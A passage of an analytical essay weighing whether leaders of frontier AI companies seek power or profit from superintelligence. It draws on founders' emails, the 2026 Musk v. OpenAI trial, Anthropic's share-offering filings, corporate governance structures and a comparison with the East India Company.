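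The email is weaker evidence about what Musk wanted. An investor who supplies most of the money often asks for a majority of the shares, and Musk later testified that his stake should have reflected that he was the biggest backer. Such terms would have been fairly normal at another company, but his partners refused them because they expected this one to become so powerful.

### Musk gives up on OpenAI

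In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He added that without immediate and dramatic action, "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance". Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI work at Tesla, suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla and using Tesla as its "cash cow". Musk agreed that Tesla was the only path with any hope of matching Google, though he thought the chance of becoming a counterweight was small even then. Because Musk ran Tesla, the plan would have given him the control of OpenAI that the others had refused him four months earlier.

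Brockman agreed that OpenAI needed to grow enormously, but he wrote that it should not be willing to destroy the world in a race to the finish: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He also called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool", so he saw a competitive benefit in restraint.

In February Musk left OpenAI's board. That month Zilis told him there was "a very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. Musk doubted that he could meaningfully slow Demis Hassabis. In December he wrote that, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He also wrote that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year and that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands.

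Musk was right about the money. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023. But Google did not gain an unbeatable lead. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and Google hurried to respond. By August 2026, Sen (2026) was asking in *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* whether DeepMind could reclaim its edge. The rival Musk had expected to make everyone else irrelevant had lost researchers and been slow to sell coding tools. Founders who sincerely believe in an unbeatable lead can still be wrong about which company has it.

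### What the 2026 trial revealed

Musk's case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity to enrich themselves, and they accused him of trying to weaken a competitor. Both sides said they had wanted to prevent any one person from controlling AGI, and each accused the other of having tried to take that control.

The most useful new evidence was Brockman's private journal. He testified that he had never meant the entries to become public, so they are less likely to be bargaining or salesmanship. In one entry, he asked himself whether OpenAI's founders really wanted to be "the people who bring elon to control of the AGI", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. He weighed this against Musk's fame, resources and good sense of what to work on.

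Brockman also thought about money. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" he wrote in a 2017 diary entry, which Roytburg's *Musk vs. Altman* (2026) dates to September and Local News Matters dates to August. He thought that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Musk's control would have taken away Brockman's say over AGI and much of his potential fortune, so it is unclear from his resistance which loss he minded more. In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, he wrote that if it became a for-profit company three months later "then it was a lie". He also thought it would be "nice to be making the billions". In May 2026, Brockman testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). He maintained that the mission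 had always come first.

The testimony deserves less weight than the old documents because the witnesses were recalling events from nine years earlier, with up to $150 billion at stake. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's claim that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI. This claim fits the founders' emails well. Altman also testified that his co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company when he died, and that Musk said maybe he should pass it to his children. The emails do not mention this answer, so it rests on the memory of Musk's opponent in court.

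Musk, by contrast, said he had founded OpenAI because Google had all the money, computers and talent and there was "no counterbalance", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He said he had accepted the idea of a for-profit arm only if its profits were capped and it closed once somebody had "figured out" AGI. Those conditions suggest he was not after profit, but they don't specify who would control the AGI afterwards. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers that many people would not want to put "the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands", according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026).

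In the reports of the trial, only one witness directly addressed the unbeatable lead. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified that whichever company built AGI first would have a very big advantage and a growing lead over the others. He thought the resulting "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity. Musk's side was paying him $5,000 an hour, according to an Associated Press report included in *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). Russell has no AI company to promote and had warned about the dangers of AI long before the case, but his testimony is about what will happen rather than what founders believe.

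On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, without ruling on whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. Their decision was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk called the ruling a technicality and said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date on which Musk's time to sue ran out was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

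### Anthropic's forecast and Amodei's essays

In 2023, Anthropic was seeking $300 million from investors at a valuation of $4.1 billion. It told them that AI models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy", according to AIwire (2023), which relied on documents that TechCrunch had obtained. Anthropic believed that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

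The forecast was very convenient for Anthropic, since it gave investors a reason to put money in before it was too late. It is also less extreme than it first appears. Anthropic wrote of "companies" in the plural, so it may have expected a small group to pull away from everyone else while still competing with each other. It did not mention governments or military power. The close race of 2026 gives the forecast little support so far, although the models that would properly test it are only now arriving.

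Amodei's later essays are mostly about states. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he favoured an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain an advantage in powerful AI, use it for military superiority, and offer to share the benefits with countries that joined. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he wrote that, because AI systems can help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He was describing a possible advantage for the United States and its allies. The argument supports tighter limits on China's access to chips, a policy that Anthropic wanted.

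The same essays contain warnings that apply to Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei disliked how some AI leaders talk as though it were their mission to bring about the new world single-handedly, and he called it dangerous to see companies as unilaterally shaping the world. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he listed AI companies, after the Chinese government and other states, among those that might use AI to seize power. The companies control large data centres, understand the models best and can influence huge numbers of users, though they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. He admitted that this was awkward for the head of an AI company to say.

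That admission is more credible than Amodei's warnings about China because it gives his critics something to quote and invites regulation of his own business, though it may still help Anthropic's reputation for caution. He evidently thinks a company could use AI to take power, but the essay does not show that he wants Anthropic to have such power or expects the first company to get it.

### What the other founders have said since

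Altman expected extraordinary wealth from early on. In March 2019 he sent Musk a draft announcement of OpenAI's new for-profit company, which limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. The draft predicted that if OpenAI succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff, and the nonprofit would own the excess. Setting such a high limit suggests that someone thought the company might exceed it, although the limit could also help attract investors.

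Altman's clearest statements about strategic power concern other people. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), he warned that an autocratic regime with a "decisive superintelligence lead" could do grievous harm to the world. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wanted superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He repeated the concern about concentration in his 2026 principles. Making these statements required little sacrifice from him, but they are consistent with what he wrote to Musk in 2015, before OpenAI existed.

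Other people have voiced fears about Hassabis gaining power far more often than he has spoken about power himself. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that he had known DeepMind would have "the field to ourselves for about four or five years" after its founding in 2010. He was explaining why he had built it in London, where rivals overlooked the talent, and the head start he described has ended. In a June 2025 interview with *Wired*, he considered whether AGI might improve itself so fast that a slight lead became a "chasm" within days. He said there were many unknowns but guessed that the change would be more incremental. He had an obvious reason to sound calm, because regulators were already pursuing Google, which owned his laboratory. Google has since moved him from head of DeepMind to chairman, according to The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?*, so his beliefs may now have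 less effect on what Google does.

Musk has said much the same in public as in his emails. In the 2018 documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, he warned that a company or small group that developed godlike superintelligence could take over the world. In February 2023, shortly before starting xAI, he told Altman privately that "the fate of civilization is at stake". Someone who holds this view might found a rival company to prevent a dictatorship or to be the one in charge, and Musk's words fit both motives. But his belief in a decisive strategic advantage looks genuine, because he has expressed it to friends, opponents and the public for a decade, often with no obvious benefit to himself.

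Zuckerberg's position has changed the most. In 2016 he called Musk's fears "hysterical" and expected machines to remain subservient "unless we really mess something up", according to a *New York Times* staff member who emailed Musk's office for a response. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) he wrote that the rest of the decade would be decisive for whether superintelligence empowered individuals or replaced much of society. He promised it to everyone and criticised unnamed rivals who wanted to direct it centrally. That September, on the podcast *Access*, he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of building too slowly was greater. He said a company that was late would be poorly placed in the most important technology for new products and value. He was describing a huge commercial loss, which could happen even if governments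 could still control every rival.

Sutskever now predicts a more crowded field than he did in 2017. He left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to build superintelligence as its first and only product. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025, he predicted that when one company made an advance, others would rush to produce something similar and competition would push prices down. He also expected companies to specialise. This forecast suited his interests, as Anthropic's had suited its own, because his start-up was far smaller than its rivals and investors would be unlikely to back it if they thought only the largest company could win. Even so, he clearly predicted several winners, although he had once warned of an AGI dictatorship.

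### The dispute of November 2026

Most of these statements assume that whoever owns a superintelligence would control it. In November 2026 the leaders of several companies argued over whether people should let such a system make decisions for them. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, publicly defended keeping humans in charge, although neither named Anthropic.

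*Newsweek* reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured giving up human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task such as driving a car. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

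The claim about Anthropic's staff is second-hand, and the opinions of some employees are not company policy. Altman and Wang also lost nothing by taking the popular side against a competitor. Still, if a superintelligence made important decisions for society, the company that trained it would have shaped those decisions, so a rival could regard even a sincere offer to let AI decide as a bid for power. OpenAI's revenue chief had made a similar accusation against Anthropic in her April memo. These accusations show that leaders think accusing a rival of seeking control will persuade people, but they are weaker evidence that the leaders themselves are afraid.

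### Who expects what

When founders talk publicly about strategic dominance, they nearly always mean dominance by a rival, a foreign state or an unnamed group. They are more willing to predict their own commercial success. The main exception is private correspondence from 2017, in which Sutskever and Brockman worried about what OpenAI's own success would allow its owner to do.

| Speaker | Decisive economic advantage | Decisive strategic advantage | For whom | Evidence |
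| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Expected over later entrants; governments not mentioned | Not mentioned | Makers of the best 2025/26 models | Investor pitch, quoted second-hand; very convenient |
| Amodei, 2024–2026 | No clear forecast | Possible | The United States and its allies; he also fears AI companies | Signed essays; the warning about companies was somewhat costly |
| Altman, 2019–2026 | Enormous gains, not clearly decisive | Possible | OpenAI for the gains; an autocratic state for the power | Draft announcement and signed essays |
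| Musk, 2016–2018 | Expected | Expected if one group builds superintelligence | Google and DeepMind above all | Private emails and a film interview; consistent over time |
| Sutskever and Brockman, 2017 | Not discussed | Expected | Whoever controlled the company that built AGI | Private email that risked their main funding |
| Sutskever, 2025 | Not expected | No clear forecast | Several competing companies | Podcast; convenient for a small start-up |
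| Hassabis, 2025 | No clear forecast | Possible, but he guessed at slower change | Whoever is slightly ahead | Press interview; convenient for Google |
| Zuckerberg, 2025 | Very large loss for latecomers, not clearly decisive | No clear forecast | Companies that build early | Public letter and podcast |

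## How to tell a company that seeks power from one that seeks profit

Several founders take the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously, but few have said what they would do with one. Someone can expect superintelligence to bring enormous power and still be in the business for the money, because that power would also be worth a lot of money. What people would give up to get power or money is a better guide to their motives than how much power they expect.

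### Three motives

These definitions concern a company's leaders, meaning the founders, executives and directors who make the main decisions, because a company has no motives apart from theirs.

Leaders with a profit motive want money for the company and its owners, and care who controls the most powerful AI system only because control affects earnings. Leaders who want control for their own ends want to decide what that system does, independent of what it earns. Those ends may be generous, since a founder who wants to use a superintelligence to fight cancer is seeking control in this sense, as is one who wants to run a country. Leaders with a denial motive want to keep the system away from somebody they distrust, and would be content for anyone they trust to have it.

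A company seeks power if it would give up profit to gain control over others or to keep a rival from gaining it. These two motives call for different remedies. A trustworthy public owner of the AI would reassure leaders who only want to keep it from a reckless rival, but not leaders who want to direct it themselves.

Most people have mixed motives, so it helps to treat each motive as an amount rather than a label. For any outcome,

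value to the leaders = profit + *c* (if they control the system) − *d* (if a distrusted rival does).

Here *c* is the most profit a company's leaders would give up to have control, and *d* is the most they would give up to keep the rival from having it. Both are zero for leaders who care only about profit.

### Why conduct rarely tells them apart

A company that cares only about money but expects a huge prize will behave much like one that seeks power. If finishing first is worth $1 trillion and finishing second $20 billion, then raising its chance of finishing first by ten percentage points is worth $98 billion, and the company should be willing to spend almost that much on chips to do it. It would also keep its research secret so that rivals could not copy it, and it might use its best model to speed up its own work instead of releasing it. It would overpay for staff, warn the government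 about foreign competitors and describe domestic ones as dangerous.

Leaders who want control, or who fear someone else having it, would also do all of this. The motives lead to different decisions only when the most profitable choice differs from the one that gives the most control, which seldom happens in ordinary business.

### An offer that would separate them

Suppose someone offers a company all the profit it would have made by coming first. In return, control of the winning system goes either to a public body the company's leaders trust or to the rival they trust least.

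Suppose first place is worth $100 billion and second place $20 billion. The company has a 40% chance of winning, and the distrusted rival wins otherwise. Leaders who want control would pay $150 billion for it, and leaders who want to deny it to the rival would pay the same to do so. The table gives the value of each choice in billions of dollars.

| Leaders' motive | Keep competing | Take the profit; public body gets control | Take the profit; rival gets control |
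| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| Control | 112 | 100 | 100 |
| Denial | −38 | 100 | −50 |

Leaders who seek profit accept both the public body's offer and the rival's, because competing has an expected value of only $52 billion (a 40% chance of $100 billion and a 60% chance of $20 billion). Leaders who want control refuse both. Leaders who want to deny the rival control accept the public body's offer but refuse the rival's, even though it comes with $100 billion and they will probably lose if they compete.

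Leaders' answers also depend on their company's chance of winning. At a 40% chance, they refuse the public body only if they value control at more than $120 billion. At 80%, that threshold falls to $20 billion. The same founder might therefore agree to share control while his company is third and refuse once it is well ahead, even though he wants the same things. So a promise to hand over control is stronger evidence of a founder's motives when his company is in the lead.

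A company's real answer could be hard to interpret for two reasons. Leaders who say they only want to keep AI from the wrong people might distrust every possible public body, and would then behave exactly like leaders who want control. It would be a good sign if they had named a body they would accept, or had helped to build one. A company that seeks profit might also refuse, because the new owner of a superintelligence could stop the payments without being punished. Such a company would want control to protect its money.

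Nobody has made this offer, and the offers founders do receive are too low to show whether they seek power or profit. In 2006, Mark Zuckerberg turned down about $1 billion from Yahoo for Facebook. He may have refused because he wanted to keep control, but a well-informed profit-seeker would have refused too, since Facebook was worth many times as much within a few years.

A few leaders have made statements that come close to an answer. OpenAI's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival that is near AGI is what leaders motivated by denial would offer. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises *The AGI Chronicles*, a book by the journalist Kevin Roose. In this account, Hassabis expected AI to come from a laboratory governed by scientists and global leaders, which suggests he would accept the public body. Amodei used to give new employees a history of the atomic bomb, and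 VandeHei reads him as a man who must get there "before the reckless do", though he says it is unclear whether the reckless are China or Altman. These statements are weak evidence, because nobody had to sign anything.

Google and Microsoft have made this kind of trade, each paying for a share of a competitor's profits and leaving control with the competitor. Google builds models that compete with Anthropic's, and it also owns 13.4% of Anthropic, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). It paid about $10 billion for more shares when Anthropic went public in November 2026. Google's shares have the same claim on profits as anyone else's but no vote on general matters. Microsoft also bought non-voting Anthropic shares, and it had received a 27% stake in OpenAI a year earlier (Fortune, 2025).

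People who expected a victory by Anthropic to put them under its lasting control would be unlikely to help pay for it. Google's and Microsoft's purchases of Anthropic shares therefore count against the idea that either company has a strong motive to keep rivals from winning, though not decisively. Both companies also sell Anthropic computing capacity, so some of the money may come back to them, and competition authorities might have objected if they had bought voting shares.

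### What it would take to rule

A sovereign makes rules that bind people whether or not they agree, can force them to comply, and taxes them. Other sovereigns recognise its right to do these things and deal with it as an equal. Comparisons between AI companies and states often confuse having this kind of power with wanting it.

Some companies have met that standard. In *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman call them company-states, chartered corporations that pursued profit for investors while exercising powers that now belong to governments. European rulers created them because they wanted trade and influence across oceans but could not afford to project power that far themselves.

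The English East India Company is the best-known case of a company that gained the powers of a government. Its charter of 1600 gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia, and later charters allowed it to raise troops, coin money, run courts and make war. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, a region with tens of millions of people.

| Power | East India Company, around 1800 | Frontier developer, 2026 |
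| --- | --- | --- |
| Making binding rules | Ran courts and governed large territories | Sets terms of use for customers, who can leave |
| Coercion | Commanded its own army | Can cut off access but has no armed force |
| Taxation | Collected land revenue | Charges prices that customers agree to pay |
| Recognition | Made treaties with Indian rulers | Signs contracts with governments and sues them in their own courts |

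The East India Company's history shows that profit-seekers can end up ruling. Its directors in London often complained that conquest cost too much, while its officers in India fought wars that made some of them rich. Once the company held Bengal, tax revenue paid for many of the goods it shipped home, so control had become a source of profit. A company might therefore come to govern people even if its leaders truthfully say they never wanted to.

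The end of the East India Company resembles an offer of profit without control. In 1833, Parliament closed the company's trading business and guaranteed its shareholders a yearly dividend of 10.5%, but left it in charge of India. After the rebellion of 1857, Parliament moved to transfer the government of India to the Crown. The dividends were safe, yet the company petitioned against the change. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, who had worked there for decades, drafted the petition, which argued that the company governed India better than ministers would. This looks like attachment to control, and Mill seems to have believed what he wrote. But the directors also stood to lose salaries and appointments, which the guaranteed dividend did not replace.

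Ian Bremmer's claim that technology firms are partly sovereign covers only digital space. His 2021 essay, *The Technopolar Moment*, opens with Facebook and Twitter suspending the accounts of Donald Trump, then president, after the attack on the Capitol. Other examples are stronger. In 2022 Musk refused to extend SpaceX's satellite internet service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet, so one businessman decided whether the attack could go ahead. Denmark has had an ambassador to the technology industry since 2017. Segal adds that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power during a dispute over taxes or regulation.

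But a state that loses access to one company's model can buy another of about the same quality. As long as the leading developers stay within months of one another, refusing service inconveniences a state but doesn't give the company control over it. Refusal would become coercive if one company had a lead that nobody could close, so Bremmer's claim depends in large part on a decisive advantage that has not appeared.

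AI companies have weak control even over their own customers. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. It can do little to these customers beyond closing their accounts. When the Pentagon punished Anthropic, the company went to court, as any other business would. The American armed forces were using Claude in operations in Iran at the time, so the government needed the company but could still punish it.

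AI companies are far from being company-states, because they lack an army, a territory and a charter that grants them public powers. Whether their leaders seek power or profit is a separate question, and the evidence is how those leaders spend money and who can overrule them.

### Money spent and money earned

Anthropic's accounts are the most useful because it had to publish them to sell shares. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its revenue in the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, fourteen times the figure for a year earlier. Its commitments are much larger. Tully counts $630 billion across seven computing contracts and says Anthropic has no right to cancel 70% of that amount. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts its future leases at $417 billion. Zinner, using the final prospectus, puts all its commitments at roughly $900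 billion over many years.

Anthropic's near-term payments look more ordinary than the $900 billion total, which looks like the spending of a company that expects to dominate the future. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion over a year without further growth. At 10% growth a quarter, the next four quarters would bring in about $86 billion, and revenue had just grown 45% in one quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned about two dollars for every dollar it spent on computing, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025. A company with those figures would want more computing even if its leaders had no interest in power.

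The long contracts are riskier because Anthropic must pay even if the customers don't arrive. Anthropic may have signed them because it believes that being short of chips at the decisive moment would be fatal, or because suppliers have many buyers and don't need to offer a right to cancel. The spending fits all three motives, so it does little to show which one is behind it.

What the companies sell is even more ordinary. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, divides the market into enterprises, consumers, governments and the companies' own internal use. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers each bringing in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. OpenAI relies largely on ChatGPT subscriptions for revenue, and in February 2026 it began testing advertisements in the free version. Meta and Google earn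 most of their money from advertising. Selling advertisements may suggest that a company seeks profit, but a founder who expected to control the world economy within a few years would also need revenue until then.

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for users. If Anthropic's leaders saw Google as a threat to their independence, this would be dangerous, because Google could put pressure on them when it mattered most. The arrangement makes sense for a company that wants sales. However, Anthropic may have had little choice, since few other companies have enough computing capacity or as many business customers.

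Internal use is the most revealing of the four markets because it has no outside customer. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan in the filing is to "close the loop", meaning to achieve recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Investing in better tools for one's own research is normal business. A company would give stronger evidence of wanting control if it kept its best system to itself long after it could have sold access safely, and gave that system chips that paying customers wanted. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that internal use is hard for outsiders to see, so this evidence could exist without their knowing.

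In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack, as Epoch AI recounted in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Anthropic gave up sales, at least for a while, so this comes closer to a real sacrifice than the chip contracts do. It suggests a motive of denial, with criminals and hostile states as the distrusted parties rather than other AI companies. Google received access, which would be a strange choice if Anthropic were trying to keep power from its rivals. Less noble explanations are also possible, since the restriction brought Anthropic a great deal of publicity and a shortage of computing power may have made a wide release difficult anyway. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards.

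The share sales suggest that the companies seek profit. Anthropic expected to net about $117 billion from its November offering and the private sale alongside it. In exchange, it now has to publish its accounts and answer to a securities regulator, and its shareholders can sue it. OpenAI filed confidentially in June for its own offering but had not decided when to hold it, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Leaders who planned to escape the law would be unwise to invite so much scrutiny, but they might accept it if they could raise the money without giving up votes, as Anthropic's founders could.

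### Who can overrule the founders

#### Anthropic

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes a single "Class F" share belonging to a company of its seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and has no claim on profits. It also determines the election of three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects the other four.

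The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they could give away 98% and still keep their say over the Class F share. People who cared only about money would sell the votes and keep the shares, so on its face the arrangement favours control over profit.

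It is less clear whether the founders gave up any money for that control. They pledged money to charity, but nothing suggests that they would have kept it if investors had refused them the votes. Figures that Lichtenberg quotes from the finance professor Jay Ritter suggest that investors would not have paid more for shares with real voting power. Since 1980, technology companies that went public with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years. The founders may therefore have given up nothing for control, and if so, their control does not show that they would give up profit for it.

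The arrangement is also fairly common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the extra votes were meant to insulate Anthropic's founders from outside shareholders. Each founder had a modest stake because the seven of them had split their shares evenly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Founders who worried about safety would want protection from investors who might demand faster releases, but founders who wanted to race would also want protection from investors, because it gives leaders more freedom to act on whatever motives they have.

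The trust is evidence against a wish for control, because founders who wanted to decide everything would be unlikely to let outsiders choose most of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that before the offering, ordinary shareholders elected two directors, investors with preferred shares elected one, and the trust could elect four. The founders now decide who fills the other three seats, so they have gained power at the investors' expense rather than the trust's.

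It is unclear how much the trust restrains the founders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. The founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their own successors. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. He also says that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If so, the founders could take back the power they gave the trust, with their staff's help. In the thought experiment, that would amount to handing control to a public body while keeping a way to take it back.

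Other terms make one-man rule difficult. If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, the trust will hold the most power at Anthropic. Founders who meant to hold power for life, or to pass it to their families, would have written different rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That phrase fits people who want control for ends they consider good, and who think nobody else is as well suited to it.

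#### OpenAI

OpenAI's founders have less formal power. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. The foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model even if it meets the company's own standards. Otherwise, Altman or someone in his place decides whether to release it. Many people sit on the boards of both the foundation and the business. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

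This structure does not clearly favour any of the three motives. It descends from a nonprofit whose founders wanted no single person to control AGI, and it survived partly because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on conditions. It also has a poor record. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later, after staff revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Sutskever and Brockman had expected a company close to AGI to be more important than any individual, but in 2023 OpenAI still depended on its employees.

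The abandoned profit cap is better evidence. OpenAI limited its early investors' returns to 100 times their investment, which few start-ups would do, and this suggests that its founders did not want private owners to have all the profit beyond that. The cap ended with the restructuring of October 2025. SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if the restructuring had not happened, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*.

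OpenAI gave up its profit cap to raise money, which suggests that it was seeking profit, though leaders who wanted to control AGI, or to deny it to others, would have needed the money just as much. Altman gave another reason in a May 2025 letter, writing that the cap had made sense when it seemed there might be one dominant AGI effort, but did not in a world of many great AGI companies. He wanted to remove the cap, so he had a motive to say this. But if he meant it, he no longer expected a single winner, which weakens the whole argument, since its first premise is that companies expect one.

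In the same restructuring, OpenAI gave up some control. Its board could previously declare that the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights did not extend to AGI. Under the new terms, an independent panel must verify any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI, until 2032. Leaders who wanted sole command of AGI above all else would have fought hard to keep the old terms, but OpenAI's leaders may have done so and lost, since the company needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure.

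Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI. Personal profit is therefore a weaker explanation of his conduct than it would be for most chief executives. But he has many other investments, and running the company has given him influence he could turn into money later.

#### Meta and xAI

Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta with a much smaller part of its stock, because his shares carry ten votes each. No trust or foundation has authority over him. This gives him more personal power than anyone has at Anthropic or OpenAI, but it is poor evidence about his aims in AI. Facebook adopted the structure in 2009, four years before it opened an AI laboratory, to protect a social network from investors and buyers. The structure shows that he likes being in charge, and it means shareholders could not stop him from acting on his statement that he would rather misspend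 a couple of hundred billion dollars than build too slowly.

Musk has made xAI part of SpaceX, which he also runs. SpaceX went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. His clearest statement about votes came in January 2024, when he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of the votes, and that he would otherwise prefer to build such products outside Tesla. Tesla's shareholders stood to lose a lot if he did.

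Musk's threat is the clearest evidence in the founders' conduct of seeking control rather than profit, because he tied it to AI in particular and not to the company's other products. He had named the same share of the votes as his minimum at OpenAI in 2017. He said he wanted enough votes to have influence but not so many that nobody could overrule him, which is a reasonable thing for a founder to want. The usual way to get those votes was to receive more shares, which would have made him richer as well as more powerful.

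### Selfish for power, in an ordinary market

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the chief executives do want power and that this is nothing to worry about. Like VandeHei, Cowen (2026) relies on Roose's book in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*. He takes the book's main theme to be the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Musk, each of whom believes the others cannot be trusted with extremely powerful AI. Since all three are already rich, Cowen finds it "too cynical" to think they are competing only for money. He believes each sincerely thinks the world would be best off if his own company won.

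He concludes that they are selfish, but "along the metric of power". By power he means a general ability to get things done, not necessarily coercion. They aim to win in the market and then be able to achieve their ends before others can. In his view, the executives sincerely worry about safety, but they worry even more about somebody else winning.

Cowen is describing two of the three motives together, control and denial. Each man wants to use the system for ends he thinks good and to keep it from two people he distrusts. Each would refuse both versions of the offer unless he could find a public body he trusted as much as himself. Yet Cowen calls the result "standard competition", with higher stakes than usual, and is reminded of Adam Smith's argument that customers benefit from merchants who care only about themselves, as long as the merchants have to compete. If that holds here, it matters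 little whether the executives want power or money. Cowen hopes that all the companies, including Meta and Google, will roughly tie for first place.

Cowen is probably right that executives' motives matter less while the race is close. But his reassurance depends on the race staying close, and the belief at issue is that it eventually won't. Adam Smith's merchants, by contrast, could not win the market permanently. Cowen acknowledges that people who think these executives could act without much constraint would see things differently, so he disagrees with them less about what the executives want than about whether anything will stop them.

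His account of their motives is also more uniform than his source's. VandeHei, drawing on the same book, gives Amodei a clear denial motive but writes of Altman that "the purpose is the mystery", because former colleagues say Altman tells different people different things. Being rich also doesn't show that a man has lost interest in money. Brockman wondered in his diary how to reach a billion dollars while he worried about who would control AGI.

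Cowen tests any theory about these companies by whether it explains their spending on computing, and he notes that investment was speeding up in September 2026 despite all the talk of a pause. This is a fair objection to the idea that the companies are about to slow down voluntarily. It does not support his own theory over the simpler one that they want money, since a company seeking profit would also buy chips if it faced the same demand.

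### Power as a sales pitch

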